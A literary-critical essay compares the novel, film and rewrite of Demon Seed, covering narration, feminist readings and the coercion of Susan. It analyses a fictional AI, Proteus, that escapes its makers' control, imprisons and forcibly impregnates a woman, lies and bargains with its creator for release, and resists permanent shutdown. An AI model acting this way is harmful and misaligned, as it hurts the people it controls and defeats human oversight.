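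Proteus can move Shenk's body but doesn't fully control him. Shenk resists and lusts after Susan, and when Proteus relaxes its hold, he groans and thrashes against his restraints. According to TV Tropes, Proteus has to let Shenk kill for the thrill of it to keep him manageable, and Arling is the victim. Proteus also uses the murder to punish Susan, making her watch it begin and then listen to the rest.

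Shenk solves a practical problem that the film never did, because a man with hands can plausibly do everything Proteus needs done. He also gives Proteus someone to blame. Proteus complains about Shenk's filthy hands on Susan, although it controls them, and deplores his lust while watching her through the cameras.

Some critics understate what Proteus does to Susan almost as much as Proteus does. The Bedlam Files says Susan gets through the rewrite "unmolested". Fraser Sherman, in *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* (2026), calls Proteus a rapist but then describes the book as a story of attempted rape. Koontz did remove the sex scenes of the 1973 novel, and Proteus never touches Susan with a machine of its own. But Shenk, on Proteus's orders, uses medical instruments to make her pregnant against her will, and she carries the child for a month. Proteus is as responsible for that as if it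 had held the instruments itself.

Proteus has taken over Shenk's body for its own purposes, and he tries to break free of it just as Susan does. The similarity is easy to overlook because Shenk is a murderer.

### How it ends

When the child is ready, Susan comes down to the basement and acts as though she has accepted her future as Proteus's companion. Before Shenk can stop her, she pulls all the plugs out of the wall, cutting the lights and Proteus's connection to the incubator. Proteus can still move Shenk but can't see through his eyes in the dark. Susan has studied the room and memorised where the medical instruments are. She feels her way to one and cuts Shenk's throat. As he falls, he knocks over the incubator and the child tumbles out.

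According to TV Tropes, Susan then kills the child. Mawr Gorshin writes that nobody knows what happens to the child, and that Proteus can only hope it will kill her. The second version is more likely, because Proteus is the narrator and can no longer see once Shenk dies. Near the end Proteus is still asking Alex whether Susan is dead, so nobody seems to have told it what happened.

Proteus finishes by admitting to a few faults and suggesting therapy. It says it doubts that people will be so unreasonable as to switch it off for good, and the text stops in the middle of that sentence. According to Collecting Koontz, so many readers thought pages were missing that booksellers received a letter on Koontz's letterhead explaining the ending. The cut is a good joke because Proteus, which has had an excuse for everything up to then, doesn't get to explain it.

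The late sequel, "Friend of Man and Woman", weakens it a little, because a computer enthusiast turns Proteus back on. Proteus regards this as a resurrection, according to Mawr Gorshin, and terrorises the enthusiast.

### How Proteus gives itself away

An unreliable narrator is one whose account the reader has good reason to doubt. Often another character corrects that account, as Susan does in her chapters of the 1973 novel. The rewrite has no such chapters, so readers have to recognize Proteus's unreliability from its own narration, mostly from its vanity. "I am not bragging, because I do not suffer from an inflated ego," it says in a passage that The Bedlam Files quotes.

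Its longest plea works in the same way. Proteus promises to end war, famine, disease and old age if Alex lets it out. It also offers cures for baldness and constipation, and adds, "I can quickly eliminate the embarrassment of dandruff." It can't tell which of these offers matters. Soon afterwards it loses its temper and wishes the human race dead, partly in capital letters. The next chapter begins, "Please disregard my output immediately preceding these words." Proteus then claims that an evil twin was speaking and that it was all a joke anyway, which strengthens the case for keeping it locked up.

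These outbursts are easy to see through. Elsewhere Proteus lies about what events mean but reports the events themselves fairly accurately, so a reader can usually trust its account of what happened. It admits that it had Shenk strike Susan but blames her for it. It says that she belongs to it, then immediately corrects itself and says that she is only in its care.

That method fails when Proteus is the only evidence for the event. Proteus claims to have learned from Susan's diary that Alex abused her during their marriage. Mawr Gorshin suspects that it may have made this up out of jealousy, while Sherman takes the abuse as fact. Sherman's reading seems better, because Proteus is begging Alex for its freedom and a false accusation against him would be unlikely to help. Proteus also later excuses its own violence by telling him "you know how she is". It is appealing to him as one abuser to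 another, and the line is much weaker if he never hurt her.

Proteus does have one strong argument. In an extract on Hachette's page for the British edition, it tells its makers that they expected it might become conscious but hardly considered that it would then develop needs and emotions, which it calls inevitable. It offers no proof and may be wrong about that, but people who set out to build a conscious machine should certainly have considered the possibility. Having needs would still give Proteus no claim on Susan's body. The film never raises the subject of Proteus's needs and emotions so directly.

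Because Proteus narrates, readers may blame Koontz for what it says. The Goodreads reader who called the plan idiotic also complains that Proteus is stupid even though Koontz keeps calling it the smartest being on the planet. It is Proteus who keeps making that claim, and the joke is that its behaviour doesn't match. But Koontz repeats the joke often, and another Goodreads reader grew so tired of hearing how much Proteus honours the truth that they kept going only because the book was short.

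### Whom is Koontz making fun of?

Koontz wrote in 2010 that Proteus is "the ultimate intellectual", obsessed with one big idea and willing to do anything for utopia. He listed Marx, Freud, Lenin, Hitler and Mao as such intellectuals, and argued that they made the twentieth century the bloodiest in history. In his view, Proteus is funny because it is vastly intelligent but has no common sense.

In the 1997 version, Proteus promises a golden age and expects Susan to make sacrifices for it. It has learned about people from books and films but has not learned which of these sources to trust. Readers on Goodreads report that it treats the Marquis de Sade as an expert on relationships and considers a psychiatrist played by Barbra Streisand as good an authority as Freud.

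But Koontz's list is too mixed to describe a type, since Freud never governed and few people would call Hitler an intellectual. Proteus isn't much of a utopian either. It brings up the golden age mainly to bargain for its release, and a few lines later it wants everyone dead. Throughout, it cares about getting a body and having Susan.

The other reading is that Koontz is making fun of how men talk about women. SFBook's 2013 review calls the book almost satirical, with the moral "man beware", and points out that Susan's father, her husband and the machine all follow the same pattern. The critic at The Bedlam Files, who doesn't enjoy the result, also says male attitudes were apparently the target. Proteus insists that it is male, arguing in part that 96% of the scientists and mathematicians on the project were men, who must have built their outlook into it. It ranks actresses by their fitness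 to bear its children. It adores Susan until she defeats it, then calls her "the bitch".

This reading explains more of the book than Koontz's own, since it covers Shenk, the diary, the father and the film stars, while his mainly explains the speeches about the future. The two are compatible, because a man who is certain he knows what is best for mankind may well be just as certain he knows what is best for his wife. Oddly, Koontz's essay never mentions men's treatment of women. By 2010 he may have cared more about Lenin, or he may have thought the point too obvious to mention.

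The actresses are the weakest part of the satire. The joke is aimed at Proteus, but it uses real women. One Goodreads reader was shocked that Proteus proposes to impregnate Sandra Bullock because of *Speed 2*, which had opened only about a month before the rewrite came out. Koontz had set out to replace dated references, but these new ones began to date almost immediately and have aged much worse than the automated house.

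### The case for the 1973 novel

The critic at The Bedlam Files makes the fullest case against the rewrite, arguing that Koontz took out the perversity and left a formulaic thriller with an even simpler plot. Worse, in the critic's view, he added many more of the monologues that the critic already disliked. Koontz had called the original more a clever idea than a novel, and the critic says the same of the new version.

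A Goodreads reader who knows both books is kinder to the rewrite, finding it more literary and Susan a stronger character, but thinks it weakens the message about how men treat women. That is surprising, since the message is much more obvious in the rewrite. Perhaps it had more force when readers saw the abuse from Susan's side and drew their own conclusions.

Another reader there, who has read only the rewrite, similarly argues that Susan is the one with a reason to be afraid, but the book shows her only as Proteus sees her, and Proteus doesn't understand fear. This seems the most serious objection, because although the new Susan is braver and cleverer than the old one, her own words appear only when Proteus chooses to quote them.

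By contrast, Sherman generally hates novels narrated by villains but likes this one, because he finds the narrator dry, funny and "quite obviously a monster". He also prefers the book to the film, which he thinks takes Proteus's side. The rewrite does what Koontz wanted, and its narrator is a better comic character than anyone in the original. But it is less frightening than the original because Proteus keeps making a fool of himself.

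| | 1973 novel | 1977 film | 1997 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A mansion Susan inherited, in 1995 | The family home that Alex automated | Susan's automated mansion, in the 1990s |
| Susan | A rich recluse whose uncle abused her | A child psychologist whose daughter died of leukaemia | A virtual-reality designer whose father abused her |
| Route into the house | From a nearby university, through the house computer | Through the terminal in Alex's basement laboratory | Through a computer Alex left in the basement |
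| Physical instrument | Pseudopods | Joshua, then the polyhedron | Shenk |
| Means of control | Sealed doors, hypnosis and subliminal messages | Locks, heat, electrodes, faked pictures and a threat to kill Amy | Locks, beatings, restraints and Arling's murder |
| Child | A miscarriage, then a second pregnancy meant to give Proteus a body | A girl with the dead daughter's face and Proteus's voice | A part-animal body that Proteus never gets to enter |
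| Ending | Susan goes free, through her own efforts, a rescue or both | Proteus shuts down but seems to live on in the girl | Susan pulls the plugs and kills Shenk, and Proteus breaks off mid-sentence |
| Narrator | Proteus, in reports between Susan's chapters | None | Proteus alone |

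## What do feminist critics make of the coercion?

Feminist critics call what Proteus does to Susan rape, but they disagree about whether the 1977 film is sympathetic to her. Johanna Isaacson, an English professor who writes about women in horror films, thinks its sympathy begins with Susan and then shifts to the machine. Others think the film is critical of its men to the end, or that Susan is too capable to be only a victim. Nearly all of this criticism is about the film, and some of it doesn't apply to Koontz's two novels, which have no light show and no husband who comes home.

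### The house and the absent husband

Isaacson starts with the marriage. When Susan gets upset about the separation, Alex replies that 73% of couples who separate are happy with it. She tells him that his work on Proteus has frozen his heart. In Isaacson's reading, Susan already sees Alex as more machine than man, so when he moves out, Proteus takes over his role. Proteus does openly what Isaacson believes Alex had been doing to her more quietly all along.

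The dialogue supports the comparison, since Proteus also complains that Susan doesn't respond to reason. But Isaacson calls life with Alex "psychological violence", which seems too strong, since Alex quotes a statistic and leaves. The law of the time is better evidence for the comparison. In most American states in 1977, a man who forced sex on the wife he lived with committed no crime. Proteus takes the husband's place and assumes a right to Susan's body that the law still allowed husbands to assume.

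Isaacson's discussion of the house relies on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who wrote *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991). Wajcman argued that men designed most household machines with little attention to housework, and that the machines became a poor substitute for husbands sharing it. American time-use surveys support part of her argument. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, despite the new appliances.

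Lynn Spigel, a media historian, makes a related argument about the "home of tomorrow", which designers and manufacturers had been promising since the 1940s. It was supposed to free the housewife from her chores, but pictures of it still showed the same kind of family, with a housewife. Spigel still finds this idea in Bill Gates's plans for his automated house, where computers would fill the role of "a full-time mother who lives in a suburban dream house".

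The Honeywell Kitchen Computer, a real product, shows what both writers mean. The department store Neiman Marcus offered it in 1969 for about $10,000 as a machine for storing recipes, and advertised it with the wish that the lady of the house could cook as well as Honeywell could compute. Apparently nobody bought one.

Susan is a poor example of the wife in that advertisement. She has a profession, Alfred does many of the chores, and Faber notices a human housekeeper cooking at the beginning of the film. Wajcman's argument about who does the housework hardly applies to her. The argument about who designs the machines applies much better. Faber describes a "male-controlled, female-occupied house", because Susan gives Alfred its orders but Alex wrote the programme that carries them out. Spigel's criticism of the ideal home, which brings the benefits of public life indoors so that nobody needs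 to go out for them, also applies. Susan sees her patients at home, so she has no office where colleagues would notice that she was missing.

Isaacson goes further and says that men's power over women has always been present in the home, so the threat in a home-invasion story comes from inside. Alex did install the locks and the terminal, but this claim understates how much Proteus's arrival changes, since Susan could walk out of the front door the day before.

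A. Bowdoin Van Riper's essay "Inside the Box: Home, Horror and Helplessness in Demon Seed" appears in *Horror Comes Home* (Miller and Van Riper, 2019), a collection about frightening houses. The title recalls Proteus's question about when Alex will let it out of its box, but Susan is also trapped, in her own house. According to Isaacson, Van Riper compares her to two other captive women. One is the depressed housewife of Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), who has a comfortable suburban home and can't explain why she is miserable in it. The other is the heroine of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), whom a religious dictatorship keeps alive because she can bear children.

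Friedan's housewife and the handmaid are captive in very different ways. The housewife can leave, although custom and money make it hard, and her problem is that nobody needs her for anything interesting. The handmaid is held by people who need her only to bear children. Susan's position after the lockdown is much closer to the handmaid's. The comparison with Friedan's housewife mainly fits the earlier scenes, when Susan lives among expensive conveniences that her husband chose and she dislikes.

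The argument about the house works less well for the novels. In both, men harmed Susan when she was a child, and she shuts herself in to keep away from them. That is almost the reverse of a housewife whose husband wants her at home. In 1973 she inherited her mansion, and nobody expects her to cook or raise a family there. In 1997 she designs virtual-reality games and presumably understands the house as well as any man does. Only part of Isaacson's argument still applies. In the rewrite, Proteus gets in through a machine that Alex left in the basement. In the 1973 novel, the house computer was designed to make a frightened woman feel that she could rely on it, much like the sales pitch Spigel describes.

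### A man's voice without a body

Faber's dissertation became a book, *The Computer's Voice*, in 2020. In it, Faber asks why people hear a machine as male or female when it has no sex. Faber combines feminism with psychoanalysis and borrows a term from Michel Chion, a French writer on film sound: a voice is "acousmatic" when the audience can't see its source. Murphy explains in a review, *Liz Faber’s The Computer’s Voice*, that such a voice can seem to know everything and be everywhere. This is a large part of Susan's problem in the film, since she can't look Proteus in the face or tell when it has left the room.

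Faber argues that audiences infer a computer's gender from its voice and its job. The talking computers in 1970s films set on Earth have men's voices and work for armies and corporations. By the 1990s, film-makers were giving women's voices to computerised houses, which Faber calls "house-wives". In the Disney television film *Smart House* (1999), a house called PAT studies 1950s sitcoms to learn how a mother behaves, then locks the family in.

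Alfred, a house computer with a man's name, doesn't fit this pattern. Faber treats it as a manservant, probably named after Batman's butler. Its voice is metallic and nearly androgynous, with an American accent, so the impression of a manservant comes mostly from the name. Faber points out that a butler runs a household without mothering anyone, so he doesn't take over the traditional roles of the women in it. A butler also knows when his employer sleeps, what she eats and who is at the door. When Proteus takes over Alfred, it gets this knowledge and control of the locks, which help it hold her prisoner.

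Faber's better-known argument is that Proteus begins as Alex's obedient son and then replaces him as a father. Susan has little power whether Proteus acts as servant, son or father. As a servant, it ultimately answers to the man who programmed it. As a son, it uses her to rebel against its father, and as a father, it needs her to bear its child.

Faber's description of Proteus as "true gender fluidity" is less convincing. Faber uses the phrase because Proteus moves between bodies and takes its name from a Greek sea god who could change shape. But Proteus watches and commands Susan in every shape it takes, and it keeps a man's voice even when it speaks through a little girl.

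Murphy objects that Faber divides male computers from female ones too sharply. HAL in *2001*, for example, is soft-spoken and concerned about the crew's welfare, qualities that people more often associate with women. The objection also applies to Proteus. It plans Susan's meals, nags her to eat during the pregnancy, helps deliver the baby and then tends it in an incubator, and much of this is the work of a nurse or a mother.

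Thompson (2016), in *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to Black Mirror*, calls the basement a symbolic womb and places the film among "monstrous womb" horror stories, which make women's ability to bear children frightening. But Susan's body isn't monstrous. The frightening womb belongs to Proteus, the father, who takes the baby after Susan gives birth and finishes growing it in a machine because he wants to depend on a woman for as short a time as he can.

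King (2023), in *Review of The Computer's Voice*, draws from Faber's work the general lesson that if even a computer can have a gender, gender must be something people construct. The 1997 rewrite illustrates this better than the film does. Its Proteus tries out the voices of male film stars on Susan and claims to be a man partly because men built it. It has assembled its manhood from films and colleagues, and the result is ridiculous. The 1973 novel is harder for a theory about voices to explain, because Proteus's reports reach the reader in print, without an actor. Yet The Bedlam Files still calls that Proteus "quite definitively masculine", and Broege gives it a masculine psyche. Readers evidently can recognise Proteus as male from the way it watches Susan and claims her, without hearing its voice.

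Collecting Koontz also lists Claudia Springer's *Electronic Eros* (1996) among the books that deal with the film. Springer's general argument is that popular culture portrays the union of people and computers as sexual, and often keeps very conventional ideas of men and women even when the characters are supposed to be leaving their bodies behind. Proteus is an odd case for this argument because it already has the bodiless existence that many heroes of later computer fiction long for, and it hates it. The story still contains those conventional ideas, since Proteus can't imagine getting a body without first taking possession of a woman's.

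### The conception scene

The rape scene begins with romantic music. A mechanical hand gently moves Susan into position, and a haze softens the picture. Beams of blue light pass up and down her body. Proteus regrets that it can't touch her as a man could, and offers instead to show her what it has seen. Susan looks calm and dreamy, though until now she has fought Proteus, tried to escape and threatened to kill herself.

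The film then cuts from Susan to a light show. Isaacson describes a camera pointing up into the galaxy. Geometric shapes surge and produce more shapes while tentacles of light whirl around them. A triangle bursts open and becomes a new galaxy, which shrinks into a single star. Another triangle settles on a landscape of glaciers and fills with light until the screen is almost white. According to Thompson, Proteus's "eyes" can detect the whole electromagnetic spectrum, so Susan is supposedly seeing things no human could. Everything then goes dark, and Proteus says, "The child is in you now."

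Isaacson's main charge against the film is that this presents a rape as a wonder. After an hour or so of showing what the house does to Susan, the film turns to the beauty of the universe at the point that calls for the most anger. The music and lights encourage the audience to marvel, and the miraculous child then seems to justify whatever Proteus did to get it. Isaacson also suspects that Susan's expression may be meant to show erotic enjoyment. If so, the film repeats the old excuse for rape that the victim enjoyed it.

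Susan's face is hard to interpret. Proteus has used electrodes on her brain, she is exhausted, and she has just believed for a moment that she watched a child die. Many rape victims describe going numb or being unable to move, which might look like calm from outside. A viewer could see numbness in Susan's face if the film gave any support for that reading, but the romantic music suggests something else, and Isaacson's complaint is hard to answer on this point.

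Isaacson's reading of the dialogue is weaker. Proteus says, "I can't touch, but I can see," and Isaacson takes this to mean that both the machine and the film rank men's looking above touch and intimacy. But in the same speech, Proteus complains about having eyes only to "watch the show", a line McKenzie quotes. Proteus considers sight second best, and has imprisoned Susan largely because it is sick of looking.

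In *Science Fiction Cinema*, Christine Cornea interprets the light show differently, comparing it with the end of *2001*, where an astronaut travels through streams of coloured light. Nobody in Kubrick's film says where the lights come from, so audiences can take them as a vision of something higher. Cornea points out that in *Demon Seed* the images clearly come from a machine, which uses them to subdue an unwilling woman. She allows that people can also enjoy them as a celebration of psychedelia, but within the story their beauty helps the machine subdue the woman.

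The preceding scenes support Cornea's reading. Proteus has recently faked Amy's death on a screen, and the film fooled the audience as well as Susan. Viewers who remember this have good reason to distrust the next beautiful thing Proteus shows her.

Cornea's point explains why Proteus uses the images, but it can't fully explain why Cammell does. They return in the film's last shot, inside the child's eye. By then Proteus has shut down, Susan is no longer pregnant, and nobody in the story is left to pacify, so the light show is for the audience. Isaacson adds that the music there is full of wonder, with no fear or disgust. If Cammell had wanted viewers to remember the light show as part of an assault, he could easily have made that clear here.

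Others defend the scene because it shows so little. Lindbergs argues that the film isn't gratuitous, since much of the violence happens off screen or behind special effects. Thompson thinks Cammell handled the assaults tastefully and left most of Susan's trauma to the imagination, but concedes that they are sensationalistic and could play into fantasies of degrading women for men's pleasure. But The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds the treatment of her ordeal deliberately fetishistic.

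Filming a rape explicitly may turn it into a spectacle, and covering it with coloured light may make it pretty. But Cammell could have stayed on Susan's face long enough for the audience to see her reaction, or shown her alone the next morning. Very few critics would want to see more of the assault, but the film leaves out its effect on her.

The charge fits the 1973 novel at least as well as the film. Koontz probably meant readers to believe Proteus when it boasts of Susan's pleasure, a pleasure the film only hints at with an expression. Susan's own chapters weaken the charge somewhat. Cornea's defence also applies, because the hypnosis in the novel has the same purpose as the images in the film.

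It hardly fits the 1997 rewrite. Shenk uses medical instruments and is nothing like a vision of the cosmos. Proteus tries to create that wonder with words. Mawr Gorshin notes that it describes the child as a kind of messiah and Susan as the Madonna. But it says this while pleading for its freedom, and by then it has made itself so absurd that the reader is unlikely to share its awe.

### The family put back together

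Isaacson's argument about the ending comes from the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who wrote about children in the period's horror films, science fiction and family melodramas. *Sobchack's "Bringing It All Back Home"* (2014), a short summary on a film blog, explains that she thought these films no longer presented the family as a shelter from social upheaval, but showed the upheaval taking place inside it. In horror, the child was often a stranger who did not belong to the father, as in *Rosemary's Baby*.

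Fathers had been losing authority, and Sobchack saw science fiction as a way for them to regain it. At the end of *2001*, the astronaut becomes the "star child", an enormous glowing foetus floating above the Earth. To Sobchack, this figure could be as powerful as a father and as lovable as a baby, so it restored fathers' authority in a form that nobody would want to resist.

The American divorce rate doubled between 1965 and 1976. In January 1973, five months before Bantam published Koontz's novel, the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that women had a constitutional right to abortion, a decision it reversed in 2022. A story about a separated woman who can't refuse a pregnancy had obvious connections to both developments.

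Isaacson applies Sobchack's theory to Demon Seed. The film starts with a broken home and ends with a father, mother and daughter in the same room, although Susan didn't choose any of it. Isaacson compares Alex to Odysseus, who comes home to find other men pursuing his wife, except that Alex sides with the suitor. Alex stops Susan from destroying the child because it amazes him. The girl then lies in his arms, as if he and Proteus had produced her and Susan had only passed her from one to the other.

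The girl fits Sobchack's description even better than the star child does. She has a small child's face and speaks in her father's voice, so the film literally combines child and father in one body. *Demon Seed* also moves from one of Sobchack's genres to another. For most of the film the child is the stranger from a horror film, and in the last few minutes she becomes the miracle from *2001*.

Stephen Bissette reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the mother in David Cronenberg's *The Brood* (1979), whose rage produces children without a father. He contrasts her with Susan and the mothers of *Rosemary's Baby* and *It's Alive*, to whom a monstrous birth simply happens. He quotes the critic Scahill, who says that the monster child in such films "is afforded a personhood unavailable to the maternal body", and likens this to the way opponents of abortion think about a foetus. The mother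 is reduced to a container and is no longer necessary to the story once the child is born.

Researchers use the term reproductive coercion for forcing or pressuring someone into pregnancy, or controlling the course of a pregnancy. Proteus does both, deciding that Susan will conceive, how long she will carry the child, what she will eat and when she may see her baby. Scahill's remark describes Proteus's attitude, since its last instructions are about how to look after the child.

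Isaacson's treatment of Alex is less fair. By the time he fights Susan, the pregnancy is over and a living child is in the incubator. Stopping Susan from killing the child is not the same as forcing her to bear it. Isaacson can reasonably object to Alex's motive, though. He seems to be protecting an astonishing piece of technology, and neither he nor Susan yet knows that there is a little girl inside the metal. He could have been right to stop Susan while still showing very little interest in what had happened to her.

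It is also unclear whether the old marriage is a prison for Susan. Isaacson says the ending chains her to it, but Faber believes she wanted Alex back. If Faber is right, the film gives her what she wanted on terms she would never have accepted.

Isaacson uses the French critic Roland Barthes's idea of "Operation Margarine" to explain how a film can expose a house like this and still end as it does. Barthes had noticed advertisements that first admitted that people found margarine disgusting, then won them over by pointing out that it was cheap and useful. He thought that defenders of the army or the Church did the same thing, confessing to small evils as a vaccine against serious criticism of the institution. On this account, Susan's suffering in the kitchen is the confession, and the shining child wins viewers over anyway.

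This comparison is ingenious, but it could be used against almost any film, since praise of technology counts as propaganda and criticism of it counts as the vaccine. The argument works only if the ending wins the audience over, which is doubtful. The family in the last scene consists of a woman, the husband she has just knocked out and a child with her rapist's voice, and it does not make family life look attractive. McKenzie finds the final scenes absurd and terrifying, and sees a bewildered woman standing outside the embrace, while Isaacson hears wonder in the music. The film contains both the wonder and the bewilderment, and Cammell seems more likely to have wanted to unsettle the audience than to reassure it about marriage.

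None of this applies to the novels. The 1973 Susan has no dead daughter to get back, and she ends the book free of Proteus. In the rewrite, only Proteus wants a family, and Susan wrecks its plan by pulling out the plugs. If Sobchack's theory explains the film's ending, it explains something the film-makers added when they gave Susan a grieving husband.

### Blue light and broken glasses

McKenzie's reading of the film's colours makes it harder to see Proteus as simply another man. Proteus's lasers and on-screen patterns are often a bright, unnatural blue. Susan usually wears blue when Proteus isn't in direct control of her, and the camera lingers on Julie Christie's blue eyes. Her patient Amy wears blue in both of her scenes. The men have no such link with Proteus, and both Alex and Walter lose clear sight when their glasses break. Alex's shatter soon after he uses a laser to shape a pair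 of lenses, while he and Susan are arguing about whether his work is dehumanising. Walter's break shortly before he dies.

McKenzie concludes that the film connects Proteus with human emotion, which Susan and Amy represent, and separates the computer from the men, who meant to build something purely rational. Proteus says that reason is the only emotion it has been allowed, but it shows sympathy, rage and conceit. On this reading, viewers should therefore understand its actions as emotional responses, as they do Susan's.

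Susan's clothes, which someone chose for the film, are stronger evidence than her blue eyes, which are Christie's own. McKenzie also observes that Susan mostly wears white negligees while Proteus watches her. The colour link therefore disappears when Proteus has the most power over her, which suggests that she and the machine resemble each other only while she is free.

Isaacson notices that Susan and Proteus are both shut in, and that Proteus is the one who constantly complains about it. Alex built Proteus to serve, and Susan lives in a house that Alex programmed. Proteus knows what it is like to be used as an instrument, and responds by using Susan as one. Isaacson regrets that the two never become allies in the film.

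McKenzie raises the contradiction by asking why it should be acceptable for Proteus to rape the ocean for human gain but not to rape Julie Christie. The question is meant to trouble people who would allow the mining, and it does. Since the 1970s, ecofeminists have argued that exploiting nature and exploiting women have the same source. Proteus fully understands only the part about nature. But McKenzie's comparison also shows the danger of using the word "rape" for both, since the ocean can't refuse and Susan does so for most of the film.

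Another difficulty with the colour scheme is that it depends on the stereotype of rational men and emotional women, which feminists have long attacked. Isaacson relies on it too when describing Alex. Yet Susan reasons well, and violent men often feel jealousy, injured pride and the wish to possess someone. McKenzie may be right that Proteus acts from feeling, but that doesn't make it less like a man or closer to Susan.

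McKenzie's comparison of colours can't be applied to the books, but the 1997 rewrite still bears on the argument because its Proteus is emotional from the first page. Its feelings are mostly self-pity and lust.

### Is the film on Susan's side?

Of these critics, Thompson views Susan most favorably, calling her "without a doubt a capable character". Thompson reads the film partly as a commentary on male intelligence as a destructive force, and sees Susan as the one positive presence in a bleak story because she has human qualities worth passing on. As evidence, Thompson cites Proteus's line, "Our child will learn from you what it is to be human."

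That line is awkward to rely on, because Proteus is complimenting Susan on how well she will bring up the child it forced on her. If she matters because of what she can teach that child, she matters as a mother, which is the role Isaacson accuses the film of trapping her in. Her refusals and her attacks on the cameras are better evidence that she is capable, because she does those things for herself.

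Lindbergs offers a sounder defence, calling Demon Seed a film about "the ethics of scientific progress in a male-dominated field". She points out that a man's invention commits the assaults, and thinks they are hard to watch because Christie makes the suffering believable. Frame Rated says plainly that the machine brutally coerces Susan, but it calls the crime "having sex with an A.I". It still finds the film exceptionally subtle.

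The men come off badly. The sponsors want metal and a patent, Walter tells Susan that she has a faulty gadget, and Alex never checks on a house he thinks is safer than Fort Knox. But a film can show its men in a bad light and still neglect its heroine. Susan suffers for nearly all of Alex's mistakes, while he gets into a fight, comes away with a few bruises, and then is holding a child who looks like the daughter he lost.

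Gary Arnold of the *Washington Post* complained instead, in 1977, that the film had missed a chance at satire. The story had the material for it. Alex answers his wife's tears with statistics, and Proteus, the machine he builds, likewise answers her screams with logic and decides that it would make a better husband. A black comedy might have kept the audience's attention on Alex and on what he had taught Proteus to consider reasonable.

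Koontz came much closer to that satire in his 1997 rewrite, where Proteus asks Alex for sympathy over how difficult Susan can be. The joke depends on the husband and the machine recognising each other. In the film they spend only a few minutes together in the house, and they talk about the baby.
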